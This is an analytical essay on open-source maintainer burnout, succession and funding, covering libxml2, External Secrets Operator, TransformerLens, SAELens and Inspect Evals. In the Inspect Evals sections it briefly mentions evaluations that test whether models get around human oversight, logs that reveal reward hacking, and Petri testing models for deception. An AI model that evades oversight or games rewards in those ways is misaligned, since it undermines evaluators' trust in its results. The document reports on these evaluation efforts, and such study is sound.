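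External Secrets Operator copies passwords and keys into Kubernetes from the services where companies store them. Its maintainers stopped publishing new versions on 13 August 2025, according to *External Secrets Operator is paused. What’s next?* by Infisical, which sells an alternative. In a notice reproduced in External Secrets Operator's *external-secrets*, the project said it would resume releases only when it had at least five long-term maintainers. Until then, the team would not issue security patches or answer users' questions, but it would still review and merge other people's changes.

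The notice gives limited capacity as the reason and doesn't mention burnout. The Stack, a technology news site, reported burnout as a cause and quoted the maintainer Gergely Brautigam, who said users often gave nothing back, "not even a thank you". Some users had warned that an entire government system would stop if they didn't get help. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of users' demands contributing to a stoppage.

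The notice described the pause as a way to make companies aware of the problem, and it succeeded. By early September, about 350 people had signed up to help, The Stack reported, and two had become interim maintainers. Talking to each volunteer for just half an hour would have taken 175 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. The team instead set up a ladder on which volunteers could start with triage, then review changes, and finally become maintainers. Releases resumed, and the change log in *Draft*, a proposed update to version 0.20.2, lists the new ladder.

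libxml2 reads XML, a common format for structured data, and is part of software from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Nick Wellnhofer began contributing around 2013 and gradually took over from its creator. He first left in July 2021. Wellnhofer (2021), in *Stepping down*, explained that he had paid for his time with rewards for finding security flaws, and could no longer earn even a minimal amount that way. He returned in January 2022 after a donation from Google.

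Google's donation was $10,000, and by June 2025 the project appeared to have received only about $1,000 more, according to Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*. The donation would have paid about $19 an hour for ten hours of work a week over one year. By May 2025, Wellnhofer was spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports, which he called unsustainable. He stopped keeping the reports secret until a fix was ready and said he would treat them like any other bug. He also stopped maintaining libxslt, a related library, which he thought would probably never have a maintainer again. He was willing to train successors for libxml2 but said there were no candidates.

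In September 2025 he left libxml2 too. In his post, *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, under the name nwellnhof, he gave no reason but promised to fix regressions in the latest version until the end of the year. The project page then carried a warning, quoted in Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*, that the software was unmaintained and had "known security issues".

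Both libraries found successors, despite his pessimism. Someone who had already taken over libxslt replied to his post and offered time for libxml2. Chavero (2025), in *Re*, announced that libxml2 had had two maintainers since 9 December. The maintainers rewrote the warning to say that volunteers would work on whatever interested them and that pressing them for fixes wouldn't work. They still advised against using libxml2 on data from untrusted sources and didn't promise prompt security fixes.

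In both recoveries, most of the help came only after the maintainers had stopped. Users may not take a warning seriously while they still get free fixes. But a pause is a risky way to recruit people, since it leaves users without fixes and makes maintainers eager to accept help from strangers. A pause also might not have saved Ingress NGINX, because fixing its design would have taken much more than a few extra volunteers.

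### Quiet successions

These cases are widely known because something went wrong, so they show what can happen when maintainers give out, but not how often it does. News sites report on a popular project that shuts down, but rarely on a maintainer who trains a colleague, shares the passwords and leaves. The statistics also leave out the smoothest handovers, because Avelino and colleagues' method records no loss, and therefore no recovery, when a successor becomes a core developer before the previous one leaves.

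The lead developer of the web server Caddy began sharing authority while still active in the project. Until then, only the lead could publish a release. In a post to users, the lead gave that right to the other maintainers, required at least two of them to approve each new release, and invited people to join the team by reviewing pull requests and fixing bugs. The lead also planned to clear a personal backlog of 200 issues because contributors' work was getting lost in it, but would keep answering questions as time allowed.

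Caddy's lead didn't leave, so this doesn't show that the project could manage without them. But the other maintainers could learn to publish releases while they still had someone to ask, and users didn't have to go without fixes as they learned. By contrast, nearly three months passed between the libxml2 maintainer's announcement and the arrival of a new team.

Researchers know little about which handover arrangements work best. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a report on a workshop of academics and industry professionals, lists how to make maintainer transitions smooth among its open questions. Caddy's rule of two approvals would at least have required Collin or someone else to approve the xz Utils release that contained the backdoor, but it would have stopped the attack only if that person had looked closely at the test files.

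## TransformerLens and other interpretability libraries

TransformerLens has had a series of maintainers since 2022 and was still publishing major releases in 2026. The clearest pressure on them has come from AI companies, which keep releasing new kinds of model that somebody had to rewrite inside the library before researchers could study them. A redesign in April 2026 removed much of that work but added some new work. No maintainer mentions burnout in the project's announcements or its 2025 funding appeal. Issue titles show no sign of abuse either, though they are weak evidence.

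### A chain of acquaintances

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. He explains on the project page that he tried independent research and became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 26 August 2022.

Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, was the next to maintain TransformerLens. He described himself as one of two maintainers, but the package page for version 1.6.1 names only him. In March 2024, he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, to become the primary maintainer. Meyer found many pull requests that had long gone unanswered. Within a month the project had dealt with all of them, merging about 30 from around 20 people, but the issue tracker was still full. The piwheels page for *transformer-lens* lists 25 releases between June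 2024 and June 2025, roughly one every two weeks.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the latest handover. Jonah Larson had worked with Meyer on other software, started following the redesign in summer 2025 and began contributing that autumn. Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, with "Bryce needing to take a step back". Larson doesn't say why Meyer stepped back, so it can't be attributed to burnout or any other cause. Meyer helped Larson finish version 3.0, and the project page still listed both as maintainers in June 2026.

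This looks more like Caddy's gradual sharing of authority than libxml2's three months without a maintainer. But Meyer and Larson both came to the project through someone they knew, and neither describes a public search. Recruiting this way has one advantage, since Meyer had worked with Larson before, whereas nobody seems to have known who Jia Tan was. It's still a weak safeguard, because it works only if the person leaving knows somebody who is capable, willing and available.

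### Two months of funding at a time

In 2025, Meyer asked for "bridge funding" on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. If donations reached $30,000, he could manage TransformerLens until the end of the year.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page records a donation of $13,000, exactly enough for the two months and Fabian's share. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library but hadn't been involved for a while, and that several of his projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, but he didn't say where the rest came from.

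Ten thousand dollars for two months is $60,000 a year, or about $29 an hour for full-time work, which is modest pay for an engineer with Meyer's experience. The short duration of the funding may matter more than the rate of pay, since the redesign took more than a year and nobody can plan that far ahead with two months' money.

One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, said that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the package. He named Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that had created them. Ali doesn't explain how he got the figure, and it probably counts abandoned student projects along with active research. If the figure is right, the full $30,000 goal came to about $60 per repository.

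### Why each new model made work

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens ran every model through one shared implementation. This helped researchers, who could run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model's name. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* guide says the shared implementation also made the library's code hard to read.

Each new architecture, meaning a new arrangement of a model's internal parts, made more work for maintainers. Someone had to rewrite the model's calculations in TransformerLens, load the published weights into the rewritten version, and check that it gave the same outputs as the original. A small mismatch could cause a silent fault like the earlier one with Llama 3.1.

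When Meyer talked to users in 2024, missing models were one of their most common complaints, and many people didn't know how to add one. He expected the problem to "grow exponentially" as companies released more models. According to Larson, support then fell behind the field and the number of open requests for specific models kept rising. This demand depends on how many new designs AI companies publish, so the work would have grown even with the same number of users.

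TransformerLens received few requests. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists 100 consecutive entries from about fifteen weeks between October 2024 and early February 2025, and only 23 were issues. Four of those asked for new models, and seven more concerned faults or settings in particular models. Four of the 23 came from Meyer or the contributor degenfabian (presumably the Fabian in the appeal). Other people opened the remaining 19, a little over one a week, compared with about 182 a week for the game engine Godot in 2018.

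The other 77 entries were pull requests:

| Opened by | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Meyer | 33 |
| degenfabian | 23 |
| 15 other people | 21 |

Judging by their titles, most of Meyer's contributions were upkeep, such as publishing releases and updating the tests or the packages TransformerLens depends on. Only one, for Llama 3.3, clearly added something new.

Outsiders sent about 40 issues and pull requests in fifteen weeks. One person might manage that, depending on how long each item takes. Suppose three of them took 60 hours each, as support for a new architecture might, and the other 37 took an hour each. Those three would account for 180 of the 217 hours. The listing also leaves out questions on Slack, which Ali says Meyer volunteered to answer.

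Users' waiting times varied widely. Version 2.9.0 came out on 16 November 2024 without a component it needed, so it failed for some users as soon as they loaded it. A user reported the fault, Meyer added the component, and a corrected version came out three days after the faulty one.

Support for the OLMo family of models took far longer to add. A user asked for it around the start of December 2024, and a contributor had sent code by the end of that month. TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the repository from early September 2026, shows that the finished code was merged around March 2026, about 15 months after the request. The change credits at least six people, including Meyer and Larson, and its history includes a long run of attempts just to pass the formatting and type checks.

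Twelve of the 23 issues were still open in early February 2025, but all had labels, so somebody had at least triaged them. In one, someone asked whether TransformerLens had the layers of Google's Gemma 2 model in the wrong order. The issue was labeled "implementation-inaccuracy" but had no comments after about three months. If the report was right, anyone studying Gemma 2 with the library in those months could have got misleading results without seeing an error.

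### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 stops rewriting models. Its new component, TransformerBridge, works roughly like this:

1. It loads Hugging Face's own version of the model.
2. An adapter tells it which parts of that model are the embedding, the attention layers and so on.
3. It attaches a measuring point, or hook, to each part and gives the hooks the same names in every model.
4. A set of tests compares the wrapped model's outputs with the original's.

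One adapter serves every model with the same architecture. Larson announced support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from the roughly 200 that Meyer gave for version 2. In the example above, cutting the work for each new architecture from 60 hours to 10 would reduce the total from 217 hours to 67.

The redesign also created work for the maintainers. Most existing code still runs, but only because they support the old loading method alongside the new one and keep a layer that translates old hook names into new ones. Larson calls the layer "a deliberate choice, not a permanent fixture" and says such aliases take real work to maintain. The maintainers may remove the layer in version 4.0. Larson has also promised to treat anything that worked in version 2 but fails in version 3 as a bug.

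Users have to change some things too. TransformerLens' migration guide lists four removed loading options, including one for splitting a large model across several GPUs. The maintainers ask anyone who relied on these options to file an issue. This is a sensible way to learn which ones people need, but it invites more requests just after a major release.

The biggest change could cause silent errors. Version 2 automatically rearranged a model's weights in ways that make some analyses easier. Version 3 leaves them as published unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. Someone who updates the loading command but misses this change can run the same analysis and get different numbers with no error message. The guide explains the change clearly, which should reduce confusion among users who read it.

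Wrapping can still allow mismatches. The bridge sometimes recalculates the steps inside an attention layer to expose them. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the developers found that this recalculation used the wrong method for tracking word positions. Before they fixed it, the model's raw scores for possible next words were off by up to 13.6.

TransformerLens also now relies more directly on Hugging Face's code, so changes there can break it. Adapting TransformerLens to version 5 of that code, for example, meant changing how it turned numbers back into text, handled word positions and managed downloads.

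### The load since the redesign

GitHub gives issues and pull requests consecutive numbers, so we can estimate how activity has changed. TransformerLens used about six or seven numbers a week in the fifteen weeks above, and an average of about ten a week from then until mid-August 2026. The pace in summer 2026 was probably much higher. About 250 numbers separate a change merged in June or early July from one merged in mid-August, which suggests at least 25 a week if the earlier change was merged soon after it was opened.

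This doesn't mean that users were asking for four times as much, because the maintainers' own work is numbered too, and language models had made that work much faster. Larson planned from the start to have Anthropic's Claude draft new adapters, and the project added instructions for AI agents that summer. A single pull request then added more than 35 adapters, with Claude listed as a co-author throughout. Adding that many under the old design would have taken years at the pace of the OLMo request.

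So AI has helped TransformerLens with its most time-consuming kind of request. The same pull request also exposed a bug in the bridge's existing code. The bridge's wrappers were stuck in training mode, in which some models randomly switch off parts of the network, so the same input could give different results each time.

Checking still takes people and equipment. The developers tested many of the new adapters only on tiny models, often with random weights, and registered more than a dozen full-size models as unverified, mainly because testing them required bigger computers or large downloads. A researcher who tries one of those models may be the first to find out whether it works, and any fault will reach the maintainers as an issue.

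Larson also spends time reviewing AI-assisted code from others. One contributor, working with Claude, sent code to load saved files for a new analysis feature. The history shows three rounds of corrections after Larson's comments. An early version looked for the wrong field name, so it would have rejected genuine files. Passing its tests proved little because their example files didn't match the real format. The reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues described this sort of checking, though here it ended in a useful contribution.

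The repository copy contains only changes the maintainers accepted, so it can't show how much AI slop they rejected or how many hours they worked. The redesign has clearly increased the project's output, but we don't know whether Larson's job is easier than Meyer's was.

At least one promised feature arrived more or less on time. Larson had aimed to restore support for several graphics chips within three months of April, and did so around July. Larson also invited users to book a call about ideas, critical bugs or anything else to do with the library. The offer is generous and probably a good way for a new maintainer to learn what researchers need, but it would be hard to keep up if many people accepted.

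### SAELens, nnsight and tuned-lens

SAELens shares several people with TransformerLens. According to Manifund's *Compositionality and Ambiguity* page, Bloom wrote SAELens and co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for interpretability. In December 2025, SAELens' project page listed its maintainers as Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin.

That list probably overstates how many were available. In his profile, Bloom says he now runs a team at the UK AI Security Institute and describes Decode in the past tense. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda was sad that Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had "decided to move on". Chanin was stepping in, and Nanda, who had asked him to apply, gave $6,800. Bloom's move fits Miller and colleagues' finding that contributors often leave for new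 jobs. Alignment may be especially prone to this because its research teams want to hire the same people who can maintain its tools.

Duong appears to be the newcomer who took on TransformerLens issues as a course project in 2024, about a year and a half before SAELens listed a maintainer of that name. Helping beginners can therefore produce maintainers in this field, even if they end up maintaining a different project.

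SAELens was still active after these changes. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* recorded a commit the day before its February 2026 snapshot, with 22 pull requests and four issues in the previous 30 days. That is about one issue a week, close to the rate at TransformerLens a year earlier. Version 6 of SAELens was a major redesign with its own migration guide.

nnsight has much more institutional support. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in *NNsight and NDIF*, and 19 of the paper's 20 authors list Northeastern University as an affiliation. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* announces a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for the wider project. That is 300 times Meyer's full fundraising goal, but the money also has to cover a national computing service and training workshops, so the library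 itself gets only part of it.

Its backlog of issues still grew. On 19 January 2026, NDIF's GitHub page showed 42 open issues and 14 open pull requests for nnsight. By 10 April, NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* page showed 51 open issues and 12 open pull requests. Open issues had risen by 21%, and stars by 15%. Two snapshots can't establish a trend, and nine extra issues isn't many for a funded team, but the figures suggest that a large grant doesn't by itself prevent a backlog.

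tuned-lens has gone quiet. It's a tool for seeing how a model's prediction takes shape layer by layer, and it belongs to FAR AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Ecosyste.ms dates its latest release to July 2023. At the end of August 2025, it counted three new issues in the previous year, none of them closed and none with a single comment. The only pull request in that year closed after 18 days without being merged. Ecosyste.ms lists nobody as an active maintainer.

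People were still using the package, which had 368 downloads in the month before early September 2025, although some of those may have been automated. Its stars had risen from 422 to 512 since October 2024, and its open issues from 12 to 15.

FAR AI may have finished with the tool. Some of Astropy's former contributors stopped because the software already did what they needed, and researchers often have no further use for their code once the paper is out. Nothing in these records suggests burnout, but users' questions still go unanswered.

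The four libraries compare as follows, with the date of each figure:

| | Maintainers | Known funding | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Two listed (June 2026) | Donations, including $13,000 from Nanda (2025) | 78 open (May 2024) |
| SAELens | Four listed (December 2025), at least one with another job | Donations, including $6,800 from Nanda | 4 new in 30 days (February 2026) |
| nnsight | A university team | Part of a $9 million grant | 51 open (April 2026) |
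| tuned-lens | None active (August 2025) | Owned by a nonprofit | 15 open (August 2025) |

The counts for TransformerLens and tuned-lens may include open pull requests, and the dates are too far apart to rank the libraries. The funding column shows that TransformerLens and SAELens share a donor, Nanda, who invited both to apply. His support has clearly helped, but a change in his priorities could affect both libraries, which also share users and former maintainers.

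### Looking for hostile messages

None of the 100 TransformerLens titles contains an insult, a threat or a demand for free work. In the bluntest, a user reports that a Llama model "does not work", which is a fair description of a bug. Another user asked, "Would you like to support models from the Qwen 2.5 series?" A third carelessly filed an issue with the form's placeholder, "Question title", still in place.

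Meyer and Larson both ask in their announcements to hear from more users, and neither complains about them. The comments on Meyer's funding appeal are warm. Callum McDougall, for example, wrote that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that Meyer had been doing "an awesome job".

This is only weak evidence that TransformerLens gets less abuse than other projects. People can put a polite title on a rude message, and the listing doesn't include the messages. The sample is also small. Even if nine issues in every 1,000 were toxic, the top of the range estimated from Raman and colleagues' work, the chance of finding none among 23 would be about 81%. The figures for SAELens, nnsight and tuned-lens are only issue counts, so they can't be used to judge tone.

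Maintainers of these libraries may face less hostility. Miller and colleagues found no entitled comments in the less popular projects they sampled, and TransformerLens had only 954 stars in May 2024. Many of its users are also researchers who may meet its maintainers on Slack or apply to the same funders, which gives them a reason to be polite. Testing this properly would require reading whole threads. If nine in every 1,000 issues are toxic, a reader would need to check about 330 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

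## Inspect Evals, a shared collection of AI evaluations

In September 2025, the team maintaining Inspect Evals expected to have about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer users and contributors promptly. Donors gave the money it asked for, but only to cover three months. In May 2026, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations, and by September it took pull requests only from people it had approved. The maintainers didn't mention AI-generated contributions when they explained the first change, and they gave no reason for the second in the release notes.

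### Two projects with similar names

Inspect Evals and the Inspect framework have different maintainers. Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, explained this on a forum after a contributor's post confused the two. UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, started Inspect Evals in 2024. From January 2025, UK AISI paid London-based Arcadia Impact to manage it. Jay said the developers were remote contractors and that a restructure was under way. By September 2026, Generality Labs maintained the project.

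Inspect Evals includes tests of whether a model can break into computer systems, will go along with harmful requests or can get around human oversight. According to an appeal for donations by Arcadia Impact, its users include UK AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's equivalent of UK AISI. Some of them run a familiar evaluation to check that they have set up a new model correctly before a larger round of testing, or to check whether a surprising result is real. A fault in that evaluation can therefore mislead them about the results of others. Faults can also spread when users copy an evaluation. CAISI, for example, based its version of Cybench, a hacking test, on the one in Inspect Evals.

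The collection grew from more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 to more than 90 that September and more than 120 by May 2026. UK AISI's figure of over 200 seems to count separate tasks, since one evaluation can contain several.

### What a reviewer has to check

Contributors to Inspect Evals have mostly taken tests from other people's papers and rewritten them for Inspect. A reviewer must then judge whether the new version measures the same thing as the original. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) draw on their first eight months of maintaining the collection to explain why this is slow.

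Papers often leave out details that affect the score, such as the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The original code may also have bugs. To check a rewritten test, the team runs a leading model on part of it and compares the score with the published one. Differences of more than 5% are fairly common, and someone has to investigate each one.

Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the questions. A small sample can make a correct copy of the test look wrong, and a reviewer may then spend hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and the contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so even a perfect copy of the test would miss the true score by more than five points over a quarter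 of the time. With 1,000 questions, that would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

Agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, are even harder to check. They may contain only a few tasks, and the model may fail all of them. A score of zero could mean that the tasks are too difficult or that a tool is broken, so someone has to read the logs of what the model did. The logs can also reveal reward hacking.

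Many of these evaluations run in containers, software environments that isolate a model's code from the rest of the computer. Someone has to secure each container and keep its packages compatible. Some evaluations need up to 32 GB of memory, which is more than many volunteers' laptops have.

After the project accepts an evaluation, people have to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changes. Abbas and colleagues call this a substantial overhead and want to automate it. Changes in other software can also break evaluations, and some stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its packages. Other evaluations can keep running but give different results without anyone noticing.

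The team also organised volunteers into five-week groups, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. Volunteers wrote a plan before any code, and pairs checked each other's work. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this increased contributions while maintaining quality, but they report no figures comparing quality with and without the groups. Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers and UK AISI paid for maintenance, so the new evaluations that Open Philanthropy's funding attracted added to the work under UK AISI's contract.

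### Asking for three posts and getting 1.2

Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to raise the project's capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0 for September to November 2025. The project got 1.2, because UK AISI's budget was tight and a new tax requirement took a share of the contract's value. The number of users and contributors had been rising all year, which gave the maintainers more work, often pull requests to review.

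The team had set itself three targets, which contributors endorsed:

- respond to a new pull request within three days;
- give any further response within 24 hours;
- respond to a bug report within three days, usually with a fix.

The team estimated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these hours, but they appear to be weekly, since 1.2 posts at 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45. Split evenly, 45 hours a week would give each of the 90 evaluations half an hour and leave no time to review new ones.

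The 68 hours include the spare time needed to answer quickly, so less work than that arrived each week. With 45 hours, the backlog might grow without limit or people might only wait longer, depending on how long each item takes. In the simple queue described earlier, the team would fall steadily behind if the average item took four hours, but could just about keep up if it took ten. The team expected slower responses and probably a build-up of pull requests and bugs.

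The estimate also left out growth in demand and urgent requests. Prominent users sometimes needed help within about 24 hours, so the team tried to keep some time free for them. One such request that took two engineers a full day would use a third of the 45 hours.

This is the clearest evidence that demand exceeded capacity at an alignment research tool, because the team compared the hours it had with the hours it needed to meet specific targets. But the team was asking for money and didn't publish the data behind the 68 hours. It also chose the targets itself. Promising a first response within two weeks would take fewer hours, though a response that slow might be useless to UK AISI staff preparing to test a new model.

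Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to add to its £53,000 contract. It said the combined budget, about £90,000, would pay for roughly three full-time posts. That would be 150% more posts for 70% more money. This may be because the team had fixed management costs or counted staff differently for the two budgets.

The six people it listed planned to work between 109 and 133 hours a week in total, which does come to about three full-time posts. Only one was to work full-time, and he was due to start in mid-October, halfway through the period. Until then, the four others besides the manager could reach 68 hours a week only if nearly all of them worked the most they had offered, since their combined offер was between 49 and 73 hours. Like TransformerLens, the project depended on people with other commitments. One had a senior job at a bank, and another was studying for a degree.

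Donors gave the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn contributed $10,000 as one of Manifund's regrantors, who decide how to give away other people's money. He thought a large funder should support the team with "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, who also funded TransformerLens and SAELens, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over, though he noted that evaluations weren't his field. They were probably right. Individual donors can help a project through a gap, but three months of funding is barely long enough to hire an engineer and teach them the code.

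### Fast reviews and slow replies

Several contributors praised the team's speed in statements for the same appeal. One said reviews usually came within 24 hours. Anthony Duong reported that maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three working days. That is 83%, just above the team's target. A UK AISI researcher called the maintainers "always responsive".

Yet the team had adopted its targets because users and contributors complained about slow responses. The complaints and the praise could both be accurate if the targets worked and the praise came from people who contributed afterwards. The praise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Arcadia Impact had asked users for supporting statements. It published every statement it received, but people still waiting for a review had less reason to respond.

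The good reviews are a little surprising, because even the earlier 1.5 posts would have supplied only about 56 hours a week, well short of the estimated 68 needed. Arcadia Impact had sometimes paid for extra contractors from its own budget, which may explain some of the difference. Demand may also have been lower earlier in the year, or the estimate may have been too high.

Replying quickly to users left the team little time to find faults before users did. Some users told the team that they didn't trust its evaluations enough to skip their own checks, so several organisations were repeating the same work. Others had to edit an evaluation's source code to change how it scored answers, or had trouble running evaluations across hundreds of machines. The team said it had too few staff to deal with these problems in advance.

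### A register instead of a collection

On 8 May 2026, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Each evaluation then appears in a register on the Inspect Evals website, with instructions for running it. Existing evaluations stay in the collection.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two main reasons. One is that the maintainers couldn't easily keep results stable while letting users install everything together. If one evaluation needs version 3 of a package and another needs version 4, a single installation can't contain both. Rewriting the first evaluation to use version 4 might change its scores. Keeping each evaluation in its own repository avoids the conflict.

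The other reason is that users want reliable evaluations, but putting every submission through a full quality check made contributing too difficult. The maintainers also pointed to Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. It also kept everyone's packages in one repository until the collection grew too large, then switched to an index of packages that their authors host.

The maintainers did not mention staff shortages, burnout or AI-generated submissions in either reason. Workload was probably still a factor, because they said that keeping up quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable", and a larger team could have done more of that work. But conflicts between packages would have grown with the collection even with a larger team.

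The change moves much of the quality checking from the maintainers to the evaluation's author:

| Check | New evaluation code before the change | New entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of the code | Required | Recommended |
| Comparison with published scores | Required, at least on a sample | Left to the author |
| Reading logs for broken tools | Required | Left to the author |
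| Confirming that the task has data and a scoring method | Part of the review | Claude checks the code |

Claude also looks for security problems, such as code that steals passwords, and checks that the description matches what the code does. These checks can block an entry, though a maintainer can overrule them. According to the register's user guide, which Inspect Evals publishes, simpler automated checks confirm that the repository is public and that the entry points to a specific saved version of the code.

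None of these checks compares scores with the original paper's. An evaluation could pass them all and still mark correct answers as wrong, and users would each have to find the mistake themselves. In 2025, users complained about this kind of duplicated checking. The maintainers plan to show how well each entry meets their standards and are considering a compulsory minimum. Showing this would help users choose evaluations, as long as they don't take good marks for code quality as proof that the scores are right.

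In its 2025 appeal, Arcadia Impact argued that without Inspect Evals, researchers would have to rely on "unmaintained research code from individual repos". Under the register, researchers again get new evaluations from individual repositories, but the evaluations all use Inspect, and each entry points to an exact version, so the code can't change without notice. However, a correction reaches the register only after someone updates the entry. That may never happen if the author has graduated or changed jobs, as many of Astropy's former contributors had.

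The register is still a reasonable choice for a small team. Under the old system, each new evaluation added permanent upkeep, so the team would eventually have had to hire more people, check less carefully or let the queue grow. The team can now concentrate on the 120 or so evaluations it already has. There are no published figures on whether response times have since improved.

### Pull requests by approval only

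After the May change, Inspect Evals still welcomed fixes to existing evaluations from anyone. By 25 September, the project had announced in the release notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) that it would accept pull requests only from contributors it had approved in advance. The rule was still in force in late November.

There is no direct evidence that Inspect Evals restricted pull requests because of AI slop, though many general software projects did so for that reason in 2026 and the timing fits. The contribution guide published after the May change encouraged people to use AI coding agents, provided that a human reviewed and tested the code. It also asked contributors to answer human reviewers themselves, because the maintainers didn't want to talk to an unlabelled AI. This suggests that the maintainers had met or expected contributors who let an AI reply for them, but not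 that they objected to AI-written code as such.

The rule may have other purposes. Government institutes run this code, so the project may want to limit who can change it. The maintainers may also prefer to diagnose a problem before anyone writes a fix, and they use the logs that users upload to judge its severity and cause. These logs should help a small team because they record the model's inputs and outputs, which may save the maintainers from paying to run the evaluation again.

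However, the maintainers and approved contributors now have to write every fix themselves. This saves them time only if reviewing strangers' fixes took longer than writing their own. It may well have, since evaluations take a long time to check, but the project hasn't published its acceptance rate or review times.

The rule could also make it harder to find regular helpers. Duong, who already helped to maintain SAELens, got a grant to work full-time on the Inspect projects. He worked mainly on the framework and dealt with open issues in Inspect Evals when he was stuck or had nothing else to do. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, he reports 56 merged pull requests, 25 of them to Inspect Evals. An outsider with his ability would now need approval before sending a first fix to Inspect Evals.

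Money was a more immediate problem for Duong. He worked on Inspect for seven months, the last five unpaid, while he looked for longer-term funding. Hobbhahn had given him two grants of $10,000. He could have earned about $15,000 a month in industry, so he received less than a fifth of that salary. He said he really wanted to continue, so he wasn't burned out, but few engineers can afford to work on those terms for long.

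Inspect Evals remains active. It went from version 0.22 to 0.30 in the two months to 23 November 2026, or about one new version a week.

### How the Inspect framework compares

Inspect has had much stronger backing. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) reports that JJ Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at UK AISI, and lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that use it. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops Inspect with UK AISI. Monthly downloads rose from 1.9 million around September 2025 to 3.7 million in 2026, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, but automated systems account for an unknown share.

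Before adopting Inspect, Apollo Research worried that outside maintainers might be slow to add the features it needed. During the trial, Apollo often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and Inspect's team added many features by the next morning. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* shows similar speed for contributors in general. Over the year to September 2025, the average pull request closed in about 21 hours, although the average issue took nine days. The project was receiving about 27 pull requests and eight issues a week at the time.

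Most of the pull requests came from two people. The table combines two accounts under Allaire's name and works out the earlier figures by subtracting the past year from the total:

| Pull requests opened by | Before September 2024 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allaire | 85 (40%) | 570 (41%) |
| The user dragonstyle | 32 (15%) | 313 (22%) |
| Everyone else, including bots | 93 (44%) | 520 (37%) |

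Inspect had just over 50 contributors in November 2024 and 155 by September 2025. Yet the top two people opened 63% of pull requests in the past year, up from 56% before that. New contributors added useful work, but the two main developers increased their output faster. In the TransformerLens listing, the top two people opened 73% of pull requests, so Inspect's government backing and many more contributors hadn't made it much less dependent on a few people.

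Pull requests are a rough measure of work, since one might correct a typo and another might take a month. A small core team can also help, because people who know the whole program can decide quickly. That may be why Apollo got its features overnight. But that speed would be hard to keep up if either of the two left.

The pace has probably increased since then. Issue and pull request numbers in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) had passed 6,200 by the end of October 2026, compared with a total of about 2,100 in September 2025. That suggests nearly 70 new ones a week, about twice the earlier rate, though much of the increase may be the developers' own work. The pace also affects Inspect Evals, which has to keep working as the framework changes. Between its September and November 2026 releases, the oldest version of Inspect it accepted moved from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285.

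Meridian Labs has also taken on other tools, including Petri, which tests models for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic gave it responsibility for Petri in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). PyPI, the main store of Python packages, lists Allaire's account on 15 packages, including Inspect and Inspect Evals. He doesn't necessarily do the daily work on all of them, and the nonprofit behind these tools makes it easier to hire people and hand work over. In September 2025, an account that appears to belong to UK AISI could also publish new versions of Inspect, so the institute could probably keep releasing fixes without him, though it would still need engineers who know the code well enough to write them.
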